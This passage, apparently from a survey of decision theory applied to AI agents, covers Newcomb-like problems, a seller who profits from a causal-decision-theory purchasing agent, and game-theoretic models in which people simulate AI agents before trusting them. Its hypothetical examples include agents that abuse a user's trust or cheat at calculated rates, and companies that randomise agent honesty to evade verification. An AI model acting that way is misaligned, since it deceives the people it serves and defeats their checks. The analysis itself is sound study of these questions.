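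The formula also permits a much worse result, in which the original leaves with $1,000. If every instance is certain to take both boxes, p is 0 and the copies never disagree. No single copy can then change the majority, so each instance does best, in causal terms, by taking both boxes. Two-boxing is therefore ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to an agent that expects to do it. This can't happen when the predictor runs only one copy, because that copy's choice always determines the prediction. Running more copies makes the predictor more reliable, but it also allows CDT to recommend two-boxing again.

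### Whether CDT can always reach the best policy

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer examine how far the simulation argument extends. They ask whether suitable self-locating beliefs could lead CDT to the policy that is best in advance in every Newcomb-like problem. They judge policies as EDT would, by what the agent could expect given that it has the policy.

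One of their examples is a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin and, on heads, fills the box at random. On tails, it runs a copy of the agent and fills the box if the copy takes one box. The agent therefore chooses once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure. Experimenters wake a woman once or twice depending on a coin toss, erase her memory of any earlier awakening, and ask how likely it is that the coin landed heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once. "Thirders" say 1/3, because on average only a third of awakenings follow heads. The probability that the agent is the copy is 1/4 by the halfers' reasoning and 1/3 by the thirders'. CDT recommends one-boxing on either view.

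Whether the thirder or the halfer is right matters when the predictor is barely better than chance. Suppose the predictor runs a copy with probability t and otherwise fills the box at random, so that R = (1 + t)/2. For a thirder, s/(1 − s) equals t, so CDT recommends one-boxing when t is above 0.001. This means R is above 0.5005, which is exactly EDT's cutoff. For a halfer, the cutoff is about 0.501. CDT therefore agrees with EDT in every such case only if the agent reasons as a thirder.

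Cooper and colleagues generalise the thirders' rule. They describe the behaviour of each predictor or similar agent as a function of the probabilities with which the agent acts. Then they ask whether the predictor or similar agent could produce this behaviour by running independent simulations of the agent and responding to the actions it observes. If so, the agent can reason as though it might be any one of those simulations. A 1997 result by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein then implies that the policy that is best in advance is ratifiable under CDT. The condition that the function must meet depends on how the simulations are modelled.

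| Model | Condition on the function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of simulations | A polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients | The best policy is ratifiable under CDT |
| A series of increasingly accurate simulation models | Continuous | Some ratifiable policies of the models approach the best policies |
| Simulations that reproduce only the effect of small changes in policy | Differentiable | The best policy is ratifiable under CDT |
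| No simulations, only weighted self-locating beliefs | Differentiable | The best policy is ratifiable under CDT |

The theory in the last row, "Generalised Generalised Thirding", doesn't require the predictor to run anything. Its weights and rules for translating actions are chosen to match how the predictor's behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy.

All four approaches assume that separate choices involve independent randomness once the policies are fixed. They also face a theorem about predictors whose behaviour can jump when the agent's probabilities change slightly. With such predictors, there are problems in which no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy ratifiable under CDT. Beliefs are reasonable here if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy that may exist, thinks that its action would influence that copy's action, and gives no credence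 to being in a situation that cannot arise. Nozick's original predictor has such a jump if it can detect randomising, because it leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises. The theorem shows only that no such beliefs work for every problem with a jump, which doesn't establish that CDT fails in Nozick's problem.

Even when the conditions hold, CDT may also permit bad policies. In another of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora takes a drug that makes her forget and has to decide twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she behaves as if she had run three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea should therefore assign probability 1/7 to being the real Dorothea and 6/7 to being a simulation. Three policies are ratifiable for her under CDT.

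| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available, and the middle one is the worst. CDT alone does not determine which of the three she should follow.

It is also unclear why an agent should hold these beliefs when nobody has run a copy. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, including a prediction. But they are looking for beliefs that would justify a good policy, which doesn't show that the beliefs are true. If managers have only read old logs, an instance has no ordinary evidence that it is part of their forecast. A causal theorist who, like Neal, recommends two-boxing in that case could reasonably refuse to adopt such beliefs.

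### Changing the act or the policy behind it

Policy-based theories recommend one-boxing, and their reasoning does not depend on which instance the agent is. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show where these theories differ from EDT and CDT. A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A mechanised causal graph gives each variable a second variable that determines how the first responds to its causes. For the agent's act, the second variable is the agent's policy.

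In Newcomb's problem, one chain of arrows runs from the policy to the act and then to the money. Another runs from the policy to the predictor's method of forecasting, then to the prediction, and then to the money. The theories use the graph in different ways:

- EDT conditions on the act. The act is evidence about the policy, and therefore about the prediction, so EDT recommends one-boxing.
- CDT sets the act from outside. This cuts the arrow from the policy to the act, so the act gives no information about the prediction, and CDT recommends two-boxing.
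- FDT sets the policy. This changes both the act and the prediction, so FDT recommends one-boxing.

When the predictor runs a copy, the policy is the code that both instances share. Setting it to one-boxing instead of two-boxing raises the original's payoff from $1,000 to $1,000,000. The graph has no variable for whether the agent is the original or the copy, so CDT treats the agent as the original when it recommends two-boxing in this graph. Cooper and colleagues point out that an agent in the simulation argument influences only the prediction or only the final choice, whereas in FDT it influences both at once.

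Once the copy exists, it is hard to say what changing the policy would mean, because a physical change to the original's code would not reach the copy. MacDermott and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where two players have identical source code. They say FDT relies on a "logical" change, which alters what the code does wherever it runs, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how an agent could learn the effects of such a change from observation and experiment.

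Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, considers a policy-maker who could decide which decision theory everyone follows. The model is a set of equations, each determining one variable from its causes and a random term. One variable is the agent's decision theory, which may influence the prediction. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing prediction when the policy-maker switches the population from EDT to CDT. If the agents' beliefs are correct and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, CDT gives the higher average payoff when Δ is below 0.001, and EDT does when Δ is above 0.001.

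If the predictor reads logs from before the switch, Δ is 0, and agents following CDT get $1,000 more. If it runs a perfect copy of each agent after the switch, Δ is 1, and agents following EDT get $999,000 more. But Sjölander assumes that CDT always recommends two-boxing and ignores any doubt an agent might have about whether it is the copy. If there is only one copy and it shares the original's goal, that doubt would lead an agent following CDT to take one box, and the two groups would do equally well.

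Sjölander also considers theories under which agents randomise. Under the best of these, the agent can sometimes one-box and sometimes two-box, with the probability of two-boxing set where a small increase in it raises the probability of a two-boxing prediction by a thousandth as much. With three copies and a majority vote, this gives Neal's figure of 0.99983 for the probability of one-boxing.

### When the agent can see the prediction

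In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether the million is in the second box before it chooses. Its choice gives it no further evidence about the box, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. By Neal's conditions, the agent no longer faces a Newcomb problem, and neither did the game-show contestant who could deduce that her box was empty.

This doesn't remove the disagreement about policies. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that if the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that always takes both boxes can expect $11,000. An agent that takes only the second box when it sees the million there, and otherwise takes the $1,000, can expect $990,010. Agents following EDT or CDT would choose to commit to the second policy beforehand, but neither theory recommends keeping to it once the million is visible.

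A theory can recommend it at that point only by evaluating the policy without first updating on what the agent sees. MacDermott and colleagues call such theories "updateless" and compare six theories, including a version of FDT that does update.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version, million visible | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
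| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Some descriptions of the transparent Newcomb problem are incoherent. Suppose the predictor must forecast whether the agent will take one box, and the agent's policy is to take one box only if the million is missing. Any forecast will then be wrong. If the agent has the opposite policy, any forecast will be right, because the forecast determines the choice. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do if it saw a full box. That is a fact about the agent's policy, and no policy can make every such forecast wrong.

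If the predictor makes this forecast by running a copy, it has to show the copy a full box. An agent that sees the million may therefore be the copy, so it can't be sure the money is real. If the agent is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the original's box. CDT therefore recommends taking one box if the copy cares about the original's money and s is above about 0.001. With s at one half, EDT does too. The verdicts in the table assume that an agent that sees a full box knows it is the original.

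An agent might also try to compute the prediction. This is possible if the predictor uses a simple rule and the agent has the same records, but not if the predictor runs a full copy of the agent on the same input. The agent would then have to run the predictor, which would run another copy of the agent, which would run the predictor again, and so on without end. If the operator left the log of the copy's run accessible, the agent could read that instead. Unless the predictor had shown the copy a fake log, the agent could conclude from the log that it was the original, and EDT and CDT would both recommend taking both boxes.

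## A seller who predicts an automated buyer

A seller may profit from a buyer's mistakes, whereas the hospital's managers had nothing to gain from the agent's. In Newcomb's problem, nobody takes money from the two-boxer, and an agent that followed CDT would refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a trade in which such an agent gives money to the predictor, although it could decline for free.

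Suppose the buyer is an AI agent that makes purchases for a company and cares only about how much money the company ends up with. A seller offers it two sealed boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and it may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what the agent would do and put $3 in each box she expected it not to buy. If she expected it to buy B1, she put $3 in B2 only, and if she expected it to buy nothing, she put $3 in both. The agent knows these rules, and both sides believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. Assume for now that the agent can't use randomness to make its choice harder to predict. The agent's net gain is as follows.

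| | Seller predicted B1 | Seller predicted B2 | Seller predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

### The two verdicts

If the agent buys a box, the seller probably foresaw it and left that box empty. The box holds $3 only if she was wrong, so EDT values the purchase at

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

Buying nothing is worth $0, so EDT recommends that.

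CDT uses the probabilities that the agent assigned to the predictions before choosing. Call them p₁ for B1, p₂ for B2 and p₀ for no purchase. B1 is full unless the seller predicted B1, and the same goes for B2, so

P(B1 full) + P(B2 full) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀.

Since the two probabilities sum to at least 1, the buyer must think at least one box is at least 50% likely to be full. By the buyer's estimate, the expected profit from buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying it.

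The agent therefore expects to gain at least 50 cents per purchase, but it loses 25 cents on average. Once it has paid, it counts the purchase as evidence and agrees with the seller that its box is probably empty. It might keep buying even after a thousand purchases had left it about $250 poorer, because it would still know that at least one of the next two boxes held $3.

The seller can profit with less than 75% accuracy. If the agent is sure to buy one of the boxes, she would be right 50% of the time by guessing, and any higher accuracy is enough if she adjusts the prize. At 55% accuracy, she could put in $2.10 instead of $3. A CDT agent would then value the better-looking box at $1.05 or more, while the seller would pay out only about $0.95 per sale on average. Philosophers who doubt that anyone ever faces a Newcomb problem have less reason to dismiss this one, because the seller has a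 motive to set it up.

### A certain loss

EDT and CDT disagree about how to calculate an expected loss, so Oesterheld and Conitzer also construct a case in which the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The agent cannot commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday.

On Monday, an agent that follows CDT predicts its own choice on Tuesday. It knows that it will buy a box and that the box will probably be empty, so it expects to lose $0.25. Paying $0.20 on Monday to avoid being offered the boxes is cheaper, so it pays. It could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. This one depends on the agent using CDT on Tuesday. An agent that followed EDT on Monday would also pay if it knew that it would follow CDT the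 next day.

CDT's recommendation also changes over time in Newcomb's problem, but causalists can explain that change, because the agent can no longer influence what is in the opaque box once the predictor has examined the agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the agent loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday.

One fix is to have the agent follow on Tuesday whatever plan it would have committed to on Monday. This saves the $0.20, because refusing both offers is better than paying it. But the seller had already filled the boxes by Monday, so the plan CDT would choose still includes buying a box.

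### Death in Damascus

Causalists developed their main replies while discussing an older problem, Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, that names one of the two cities. The man will survive only if he is in the other city.

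Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, follows the man's reasoning. If he thinks the book probably says Damascus, CDT recommends Aleppo. But once he expects to go to Aleppo, he has evidence that the book says Aleppo, so Damascus looks better. When he leans towards Damascus, Aleppo looks better again. Philosophers call this decision instability. Neither choice is ratifiable, because neither still looks best once he expects to make it.

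Newcomb's problem has a ratifiable choice, which is two-boxing. The seller's offer has none. An agent that expects to buy B1 would rather buy B2, and one that expects to buy B2 would rather buy B1. If it expects to buy nothing, both boxes are probably full, and each looks worth at least 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25. (This matters for agents trained by reward, some of which can settle only on ratifiable policies.)

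### Deliberating until the beliefs settle

Many causalists think an agent shouldn't act on its first calculation. Armendt argues that a rational choice uses all the agent's relevant beliefs at the time, including what it has just learned by noticing which option it leans towards. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, describes deliberation as a loop. The agent calculates the value of each option, raises its probability of choosing the one that looks best, revises its beliefs about the prediction, and repeats until nothing changes. In Death in Damascus, the loop stops when the man thinks he is equally likely to go to either city. Both cities then look equally good to him, so something other than his reasons has to break the tie.

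In the seller's offer, the loop doesn't lead the agent to decline. When the agent is equally inclined towards B1 and B2, each box still seems at least 50% likely to be full, so buying either looks better than buying nothing. Solomon concedes that in the Frustrater, a similar case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells in which the chooser can also take an envelope containing a sure $40, deliberation reduces the probability of taking the envelope to zero.

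The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the loop can nonetheless protect the buyer. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, he objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer apply CDT to the beliefs the agent held before it deliberated. He prefers a version of CDT in which an option must look best at the moment of choice, so the agent stays undecided between the boxes. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, this agent gains at least $0.50 on average, while an agent following EDT declines and gains nothing. The undecided agent also has no reason to pay on Monday.

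If the seller can foresee how the indecision will end, there is neither a stable choice nor a stable state of indecision. Schwarz finds declining intuitively better than buying in that case, but he could understand someone who said that rationality does not determine what to do.

A software buyer can be predictable or unpredictable. A deterministic program breaks a tie the same way every time, so a seller with a copy can find out which box it will pick. A language model that samples its words is harder to predict only if it picks the two boxes about equally often. If it picks B1 in 75% of runs, a seller who always predicts B1 earns her 25 cents per sale.

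Deliberation could also remove evidentialists' advantage. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) extends the tickle defence by arguing that an agent can learn from deliberation everything its act would reveal. An EDT buyer that had learned all this would no longer treat its purchase as further evidence, so it would agree with CDT about the boxes.

### Randomising against the seller

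The agent could also toss a coin to choose between B1 and B2. If the seller can't predict the coin, the agent gains at least $0.50 on average. But CDT never requires the coin toss, because the agent can't expect to gain more from a random choice between two boxes than from the box it rates higher. CDT permits the toss only when the agent rates the boxes equally. An agent that breaks such ties alphabetically also follows CDT, and the seller can predict its choice.

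Ahmed used this gap against CDT by adding a coin to Death in Damascus. For a small fee, the man can let a coin that Death cannot predict decide where he goes. Ahmed thought the man should obviously pay, since the coin gives him an even chance of survival. CDT seems to imply that he shouldn't, because while he is undecided, going straight to either city also seems to give him an even chance. The blog post *Dicing with death* replies that the comparison depends on what Death can foresee. In the post, survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and the fee is d.

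| What Death can foresee | Average for CDT, if the man stays undecided | Average for EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how his indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how his indecision ends | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's objection works only in the third case. The post argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision there, because the man would know that indecision meant death. CDT doesn't recommend any other choice either, although deciding to use the coin is the best of the unstable options. A deterministic purchasing agent that could buy random numbers from an outside service would be in this position.

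The seller may be able to punish randomising by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts it, since the decision to use a coin may be as predictable as any other. A random purchase would then lose money, but the agent might also decide not to buy at all, because it could no longer be sure that either box is full. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore suggest that the seller watch for randomising and empty the boxes if she sees it. Randomising would then cause the loss, so an agent following CDT would buy a box without randomising.

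Indecision can be just as harmful. In another post, Schwarz imagines that Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but that Death's sister kills anyone who ends up undecided. He suggests that the man should then just pick a city, even though neither choice is ratifiable. Randomising therefore protects the agent only when the seller cannot predict the result or penalise the agent for randomising.

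### Making the agent more cautious

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume a risk-neutral buyer. Solomon shows that a risk-averse version of CDT can recommend the envelope in the Frustrater. He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which starts from an option's worst outcome and gives possible improvements on it less weight than their probability, for example by replacing a probability p with p².

Solomon doesn't discuss the seller's offer, but the same calculation applies. If a box seems 50% likely to be full, its risk-weighted value is

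−$1 + 0.5² × $3 = −$0.25,

so the agent declines. The protection is limited, because an agent that expects to decline has reason to think that both boxes are full, and buying then looks attractive again. A more accurate seller could also raise the prize. If she were right 90% of the time, she could put in $5. A box that seemed 50% likely to be full would then have a risk-weighted value of $0.25, and she would still keep $0.50 of every dollar on average.

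Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a change that works better. The agent considers several sets of probabilities instead of one, including a set on which B1 is probably empty and another on which B2 is. It then judges each option by the set that gives that option the lowest expected value. Buying either box now looks like a bad purchase, so the agent declines, though it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A causalist can therefore avoid the loss without accepting one-boxing, but has to give up ordinary expected utility.

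### Whether the offer is a fair test

A causalist could refuse to judge CDT by this offer, for example by arguing that an agent someone can predict isn't really following CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it, so on this view no such program could follow CDT. The theory would then be useless for many of the agents developers might want to build with it.

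Another defence of CDT is that the set-up favours evidentialists. Schwarz argues this about a related case by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in which a chooser takes one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next. If the predictor foresaw both choices, the next box holds $100 more than the one in hand, so CDT recommends swapping. But the predictor puts $0 in the box she expects the chooser to end up with, so a chooser who follows CDT loses $60, while one who follows EDT keeps the first box and breaks even. Schwarz replies that the two choosers weren't in equal positions, because the predictor had put −$100 in the causalist's first box and $0 in the evidentialist's.

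The same reply applies to the seller's boxes. An EDT agent declines, and three times in four it leaves behind two full boxes, either of which would have earned it $2. A CDT agent is usually offered only one full box, and it buys the empty one. The reply shows that the EDT agent passes up money, as the one-boxer does. It works less well as a defence of buying, because the CDT agent could also have declined and kept its dollar.

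### What the seller needs

The seller needs a way to predict the agent better than chance, such as logs of its purchases or access to the same model. People can often be predicted this well. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people by looking for patterns in past moves. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

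The agent must also be unable to work out the seller's forecast. If it has the same records and can work out the forecast, it can buy the box she filled. The seller doesn't have to know what is in the boxes, because an outside predictor could fill them and give them to her sealed. The agent must also trust that somebody filled them by the stated rule. Otherwise it has no reason to think that either box holds $3, and CDT may recommend declining.

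If the seller predicts by running a copy of the agent, the agent may be unsure whether it is the copy. This uncertainty can lead CDT to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't make declining ratifiable here. Suppose a deterministic agent expects both itself and its counterpart to decline. If it is the original, both boxes are probably full, and buying one would earn $2. If it is the copy, its answer makes no difference because the original won't buy anything, so buying still looks better overall.

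*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) lists a "money pump" among the ways an AI system that follows CDT could fail. The trade Oesterheld and Conitzer describe is hypothetical, and the rock-paper-scissors program they cite played against people. A real seller would also have to find a purchasing agent that follows CDT closely enough to buy a sealed box from someone who profits when the box is empty. The company could block the trade by forbidding its agent to buy sealed boxes, which would not require settling any question in decision theory.

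## A person who can simulate an AI agent before trusting it

The predictors in the earlier cases follow fixed rules. The hospital's managers always make a forecast before they decide, and the seller always fills the boxes that she expects the buyer to leave. A person deciding whether to trust an AI agent can also choose whether to predict its behavior, which takes time or money. The agent's developer may then gamble that the person won't. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study a game in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do. They describe Newcomb's problem as a variant in which the predictor doesn't act strategically.

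Suppose a shop owner is deciding whether to let another company's AI agent sell some of her stock. If the agent honours her trust, it sells the stock at a fair price, and she gains $10 while the company earns a $1 commission. If it abuses her trust, it sells the stock far too cheaply to a buyer who pays the company $2 on the side, and she loses $10. If she keeps her stock, neither side gains or loses anything. The agent's only goal is to make money for its company.

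If she can't simulate the agent, she keeps her stock, because she knows the agent would earn more by abusing her trust than by honouring it. They miss a deal that could have left both better off.

Now suppose she can pay $1 to run a copy of the agent and learn exactly what the agent will do. If she does, she trusts the agent only if it will honour her trust. The agent doesn't find out whether she ran a copy. In the table, her gain comes first and the company's second.

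| | Agent honours trust | Agent abuses trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust without simulating | $10, $1 | −$10, $2 |
| Simulate, then decide | $9, $1 | −$1, $0 |
| Keep the stock | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

### How often each side cheats or checks

If the owner always simulated, the company would always supply an honest agent. She could then save $1 by not simulating, but once she stopped, the company would earn more from a dishonest agent. Trade is therefore stable only if both sides vary what they do. This is a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy and at least one side chooses at random.

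Let a be the probability that the agent abuses her trust. Trusting it without simulating is worth

10 × (1 − a) − 10 × a = 10 − 20a

to the owner, and simulating first is worth

9 × (1 − a) − 1 × a = 9 − 10a.

These are equal when a is 0.1. If the agent abused her trust less often than that, she would never simulate, and if it did so more often, she would never trust it blindly.

Let s be the probability that she simulates. An honest agent earns $1 either way. A dishonest one earns $2 if she doesn't simulate and nothing if she does, so it averages 2 × (1 − s) dollars. The company is indifferent between the two agents when s is one half.

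So the agent abuses her trust 10% of the time, and she simulates it half the time and otherwise trusts it without checking. She expects to gain $8 and the company expects to gain $1, instead of nothing each. The 10% could mean that one in ten of the company's agents is dishonest, or that the company chose this one's instructions at random.

Kovařík and colleagues use an example with larger sums. Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers an AI assistant to manage them. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble share a profit of $50,000. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice can hire a programmer for $7,000 to simulate the assistant. In the equilibrium with simulation, the assistant defects 7% of the time and Alice simulates five times in six. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

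The shop owner wouldn't simulate more often if simulating became cheaper. She has to simulate just often enough to make the company indifferent between honesty and dishonesty, and the company's earnings don't depend on what she pays. A lower price makes the agent more honest. If simulating costs c dollars, the agent abuses her trust with probability c/10, and she expects to gain 10 − 2c dollars. At ten cents, the agent abuses her trust 1% of the time and she expects to gain $9.80, though she still simulates half the time. Above $5, simulating is no longer worthwhile and she keeps her stock. If the side payment for cheating rose from $2 to $4, the agent would be as honest as before, but she would have to simulate 75% of the time.

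The outcome without trade also remains possible. If the agent is dishonest at least 90% of the time, simulating it isn't worth $1, so the owner keeps her stock. The company then has no reason to make the agent more honest, because nobody is dealing with it. This outcome would disappear only if someone paid her to simulate the agent.

### The developer's choice and the agent's choice

The calculation assumes that the company settles the agent's behaviour before the owner runs the copy. Honest instructions then cause the copy to behave honestly, so EDT and CDT give the company the same advice. The company should supply an honest agent if the owner simulates more than half the time and a dishonest one if she simulates less.

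The theories disagree if the agent decides for itself after she has run the copy. Suppose it doesn't yet know whether it will get the stock. Under CDT, abusing her trust is worth twice as much as honouring it, whatever probability the agent assigns to being trusted. This may not hold if the agent might itself be the copy. Under EDT, the agent's choice is evidence of what the copy did, so it should honour her trust if she simulates more than half the time. Once it has the stock, its choice is no longer evidence about whether she will trust it, so EDT also recommends abusing her trust, as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. A policy-based theory such as FDT recommends honouring her trust if the company would have chosen an honest agent in advance.

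An agent that follows CDT and knows it is the original would therefore cheat whenever it could. If the copy reasoned the same way, the owner would see it cheat and keep her stock. So the company, like the developer of the hospital's agent, would do better with an agent that sticks to honest instructions.

### When simulation helps both sides and when it harms both

In what Kovařík and colleagues call a generalised trust game, lack of trust in the agent is the only obstacle to cooperation. If the agent could bind itself to one action in advance and the person then chose her best response, the result would always be better for both of them than any equilibrium of the original game. They prove that if simulating the agent reduces the person's payoff by a small enough amount, such a game has an equilibrium in which she sometimes simulates and both sides do better than in any equilibrium without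 simulation. One condition is that when several responses are equally good for the person, they must also be equally good for the agent.

Simulating the agent does not help in the prisoner's dilemma. Even if the person learned that the agent was going to cooperate, she would gain by defecting, so paying to find out would be pointless. Her own temptation to defect is also an obstacle to cooperation, and simulating the agent does not remove it.

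In other games, simulation can benefit one side at the other's expense or harm both.

| Game | Person who can simulate | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game | Gains | Gains |
| Guessing a number | Gains | Loses |
| Commitment game | Loses | Gains |
| Joint project with a password | Loses | Loses |

In the guessing game, the person and the agent each pick a number. If the numbers match, the agent pays the person $1. Otherwise, the person pays the agent $1. A person who can easily simulate the agent can match its number every time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the option to simulate the agent never hurts the person and never helps the agent.

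The commitment game is less intuitive, because having a free option can leave the person worse off even though nobody forces her to use it. She chooses between U and D, and the agent chooses between L and R. Her payoff is listed first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, L is better for the agent whatever the person does. She therefore plays D and gets 2, while the agent gets 1. If the agent expects her to find out its move first, it can play R instead. Her best response is then U, which gives her 1 and the agent 2. She would prefer the agent to know that she couldn't simulate it.

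In the password game, one player proposes a joint business to a second player that would earn each of them 100. The second player then locks its share in an account with a four-letter password. The first player could try to guess the password, but a wrong guess means jail, so without simulation she leaves the account alone and the business goes ahead. If she could easily simulate the second player, she would learn the password and take the money. The second player foresees this and turns down the business, so both are worse off. Cooperation fails here because too much information about the agent is available, whereas in the trust game it failed because there was too little information about the agent.

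There are also games in which both sides do best when simulation takes a moderate amount of resources. Kovařík and colleagues describe one where cooperation is profitable, but the terms are unfair to the person if she never simulates the agent and unfair to the agent if she always does. If either side can walk away, they cooperate only when simulation takes some resources, but not so many that it isn't worth using.

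Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether simulation helps both sides is "co-NP-hard" in general, so no known method is fast for every game. The task is much easier if simulating the agent lowers the person's payoff only slightly and no two outcomes give a player exactly the same payoff. An algorithm can then find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. These results assume that a person who simulates always makes her best response to what she learns. They don't cover someone who would punish a dishonest agent even when that lowers her own payoff.

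### Learning only the agent's probabilities

The shop owner was able to learn exactly what the agent would do. If the agent is instead a language model that samples its words at random, she could run many copies to estimate how often it cheats, but she couldn't learn whether it will cheat this time. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines this case, assuming that simulation reveals the probabilities with which the agent acts but not how its random choices will turn out.

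They illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors. If an agent picks each move with probability 1/3, learning this doesn't help its opponent. But if the developer picks at random among three agents, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, an opponent who can simulate the chosen agent learns its move.

In the shop owner's game, this change removes the whole benefit of simulation. Suppose the company is about to supply a completely honest agent. It could instead supply one that cheats 1% of the time. If the owner discovered this, she would still hand over her stock, because trusting the agent would be worth $9.80. By the same reasoning, the company can raise the rate to 50%, at which trusting the agent is worth exactly nothing. The $1 she has paid doesn't stop this, because she can't get it back by refusing to trade. An agent that cheats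 half the time earns the company $1.50 on average if she trusts it, so the company prefers it to any more honest agent. But then simulating can't gain her anything, so she doesn't simulate, and without simulation she keeps her stock. (The argument assumes that she trusts the agent when she is indifferent. If she didn't, the company could set the rate slightly below 50%.)

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose the agent sees the person's move before it acts, and never picks an option when another would be better for both of them. Then letting the person learn the probabilities of the agent's actions cannot create an equilibrium that is better for both sides than every equilibrium of the original game. The agent can be just cooperative enough for her to go ahead, which leaves her no profit to cover the cost of simulating.

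The benefit can return if the person can trust the agent partially. In one of their examples, Alice can lend Bob $100,000, which his robot will invest. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Full trust | Partial trust | Walk out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Robot defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

The robot can't tell full trust from partial trust. Alice prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88% of the time. Below that rate, she would switch to partial trust, which is much less profitable for Bob. He therefore has a reason to keep the robot cooperating 88% of the time, and Alice makes a profit at that rate.

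If simulation costs $2,000, then in equilibrium Bob supplies the 88% robot 92% of the time and otherwise one that always defects. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise partially trusts the robot. Her expected gain is about $3,400 and his is about $17,200. Without simulation, she would walk out and both would get nothing. The theorem behind the example applies only if partial trust offers Alice a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust, and Bob gains enough from honest dealing under full trust.

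Learning only probabilities can also help when the two sides have to coordinate as well as trust each other. For example, they might have to agree on one of several projects, each of which gives the agent a chance to cheat. The paper proves that simulation can make both sides better off if they prefer different projects and the agent would lose enough by being left without a partner.

Both sides are sometimes better off when a simulation reveals less. In the password game, an agent could protect its account by generating the password at random, because the person would learn only that every password was equally likely. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues use this idea to build a game in which both sides benefit if the person can learn the agent's probabilities, but not if the person can learn its exact choice.

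### When each side predicts the other

If two agents each plan to run a copy of the other and do whatever the copy does, every copy must first run another copy, and none ever reaches a decision.

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a setting in which this need not happen. Two people each submit a program to play a game for them, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither person could do better by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

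The earliest cooperative solution is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to four works published between 1984 and 2004. If both players submit this program, each gets 2. If one player submitted anything else, the other's program would defect, and the first player would get at most 1. This solution is fragile because the players must agree on the exact program. Two programs that behaved identically would defect against each other if one contained an extra space.

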